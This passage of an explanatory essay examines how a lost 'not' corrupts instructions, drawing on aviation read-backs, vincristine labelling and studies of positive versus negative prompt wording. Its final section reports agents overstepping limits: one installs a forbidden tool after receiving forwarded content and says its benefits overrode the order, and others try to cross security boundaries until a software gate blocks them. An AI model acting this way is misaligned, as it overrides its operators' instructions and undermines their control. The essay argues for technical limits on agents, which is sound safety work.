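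Developers can also use a prompt to adjust how readily an agent acts. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes one prompt for Claude to infer the most useful action and proceed, and another for it to hold back unless the user clearly asks for changes. Each sets a general default, so deleting files or sending money would still need separate rules. The cautious prompt also begins with "Do not", and the model could miss that negation too.

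### Reading an instruction back

Pilots repeat clearances and runway instructions to the air traffic controller, who listens for mistakes and corrects them. In many hospitals, a nurse who takes an order by telephone writes it down and reads it back. A reply of "OK" would sound the same whether or not the listener had missed a "not". After a read-back, a lost negation goes uncorrected only if the speaker also overlooks it. If users notice nine out of ten such errors, a confirmed read-back lowers the odds of an error about the backups from 1 in 300 to 1 in 3,000, which is low enough for the agent to act.

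The 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people, shows how a partly heard reply can mislead. The KLM crew reported that they were "now at take-off". The controller replied "OK" and, after a pause, told them to stand by. A radio call from the other aircraft interfered with that instruction, so the crew clearly heard only the "OK".

Aviation authorities later reserved the word "take-off" for giving or cancelling permission to take off. In other messages, controllers say "departure". They also tell pilots to "hold short" of a runway rather than not to cross it. Interference that removes one word could turn "do not cross" into "do cross", but it would only leave "hold short" incomplete.

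An agent can phrase its questions so that the answers are hard to misinterpret. If it asks "So you don't want me to delete them?", both "yes" and "no" are ambiguous. "Should I delete them?" is clearer, but the answer may be a single short word, which speech recognisers often get wrong. "Should I delete the backups or keep them?" prompts the user to say "delete" or "keep", which are harder to confuse.

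### Warnings that survive the loss of a word

Hospitals have a similar problem with vincristine, a cancer drug that staff must inject only into a vein. Injecting it into the fluid around the spinal cord (the intrathecal route) is fatal in 85% of cases, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *High Risk Medication Alert*. ISMP Canada, a medication safety organisation, describes the death of a 21-year-old woman in Hong Kong in July 2007 after such an injection. The World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 55 reports of the error since 1968.

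If a label read "Not for intrathecal use", losing the word "Not" would turn it into an instruction to inject the drug into the spine, which is fatal. After the death in Hong Kong, the WHO recommended the wording "FOR INTRAVENOUS USE ONLY - FATAL IF GIVEN BY OTHER ROUTES". Losing any one word from this would not produce an instruction to inject the drug into the spine. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for the US uses the same words, and the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service requires "positive messaging" about the route in the largest practical font.

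Other official wording is less consistent. Relias Media's *Joint Commission issues alert on vincristine administration* reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommended that syringes carry the words "FATAL IF GIVEN INTRATHECALLY". That names the forbidden route, so a torn label could leave only "given intrathecally". The NSW Clinical Excellence Commission's *High-Risk Medicine Standard* (2024) asks for the positive warning but also requires the outer wrap to state, "Do not remove covering until moment of infusion". Without the "not", "until" would make little sense, so a reader might notice the omission.

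There is little evidence that the wording itself saves lives. The NHS guidance cites no trial that compares labels, and the error is so rare that a trial could hardly measure its effect on deaths. Hospitals also adopted the wording alongside a stronger measure. For adults, the NHS requires pharmacies to supply the drug in a 50 ml bag instead of a syringe, and the Joint Commission recommended a volume too large to inject into the spine. A large bag makes the mistake difficult even if nobody reads the label, so a fall in deaths would not show that the words had helped. Children's doses still come in syringes of 10 ml or more, so the label probably matters more for them.

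### Positive wording in prompts

Anthropic's prompting guide advises developers to "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do". For example, it replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing paragraphs. But the guide reports no experiment to support this advice, and one of its sample prompts contains both "DO NOT" and "NEVER".

The best test so far had mixed results. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 short tasks with a required number of words and varied only how they expressed the requirement. The first four rows below cover eleven models, and the last four come from a second experiment with nine.

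| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 54.9% |
| A longer positive sentence | 48.2% |
| A positive sentence with the number at the end | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 33.8% |

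The plain positive instruction beat the plain prohibition by about ten points. But the double negative did just as well as the positive wording, and moving the number to the end of a positive sentence did almost as much harm as using "avoid", so sentence structure explains much of the difference. When the task was to produce JSON, a strict data format, the order reversed, with 13.1% success for the positive wording, 16.1% for "do not" and 20.6% for "avoid".

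All five people who judged what the word-count instructions meant agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words. The models still did 12.2 points worse with it than with the positive version, so ambiguity can't explain the difference.

A third task comes closer to a polarity flip. When six models had to use a given word exactly once, they succeeded in 77.4% of cases with the positive wording, 55.3% with "do not" and 44.3% with "avoid". Across seven models, the share of answers that left the word out rose from 22.8% with the positive wording to 58.9% with "avoid". The models may have applied "avoid" to the word itself instead of to using it the wrong number of times, which would be a scope error.

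None of these instructions was a safety rule. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of programming rules, also suggests that positive rules "appear easier to follow", but it did not test the same rule in both forms. Its models mainly broke rules that conflicted with how they usually write code. Developers are most likely to write a prohibition when a model has an unwanted habit, so prohibitions may fail more often because they address harder cases.

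Models can follow plain prohibitions well. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using any word on a forbidden list, as in the game Taboo. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules in 98.5% of its descriptions when it received the list in advance, and in 34.0% when it didn't know which words were forbidden. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed them in 92.3% with reasoning and 72.2% without it.

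Positive wording has not been shown to make models obey safety rules more often, but one reason to use it is that a rule stating what is allowed can lose a word without turning into its opposite. This works best when few actions are allowed. A vincristine label can name the one permitted route, but "Don't email customers" leaves thousands of other actions open, too many to name. For an agent, the closest equivalent to the label would be a list of the tools it may use.

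A rule can also state both a prohibition and an alternative. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes rules for coding agents with separate fields for when the rule applies, what not to do, any exceptions and what to do instead. If a summary lost the prohibition but kept the alternative, the agent would still have a safe action to take. A program could also check that both fields were filled in, which is easier than detecting a missing "not" in a sentence.

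### Limits that don't depend on wording

When an action could do serious harm, the best protection may be a technical block that prevents the agent from taking it, much as supplying vincristine in an infusion bag instead of a syringe helps prevent fatal injections into the spine. An agent can lose a prohibition from its context or override one that is still there. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had been told to be resourceful but not to install a particular tool. After receiving forwarded content, it installed the tool without waiting for permission. When asked later, it said that the benefits "surely" invalidated the earlier order to stand down.

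*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that in several categories, coding agents behaved worse with written guidelines alone than with no guidelines. Restricting their tools worked better. For example, one tool let an agent edit a single function but not overwrite the whole file.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a software gate checked coding agents' actions at several security boundaries. One agent tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 steps the gate controlled, and the gate stopped it every time. The comparison with a written rules file was incomplete because a script error switched the gate on in some runs meant to go without it.

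A gate applies its settings regardless of the agent's instructions, so a "not" lost from the conversation cannot open it. But a person must enter those settings, and reversing one by mistake would block the permitted action and allow the forbidden one. Trying one permitted action and one forbidden action before the agent starts work would reveal the mistake.
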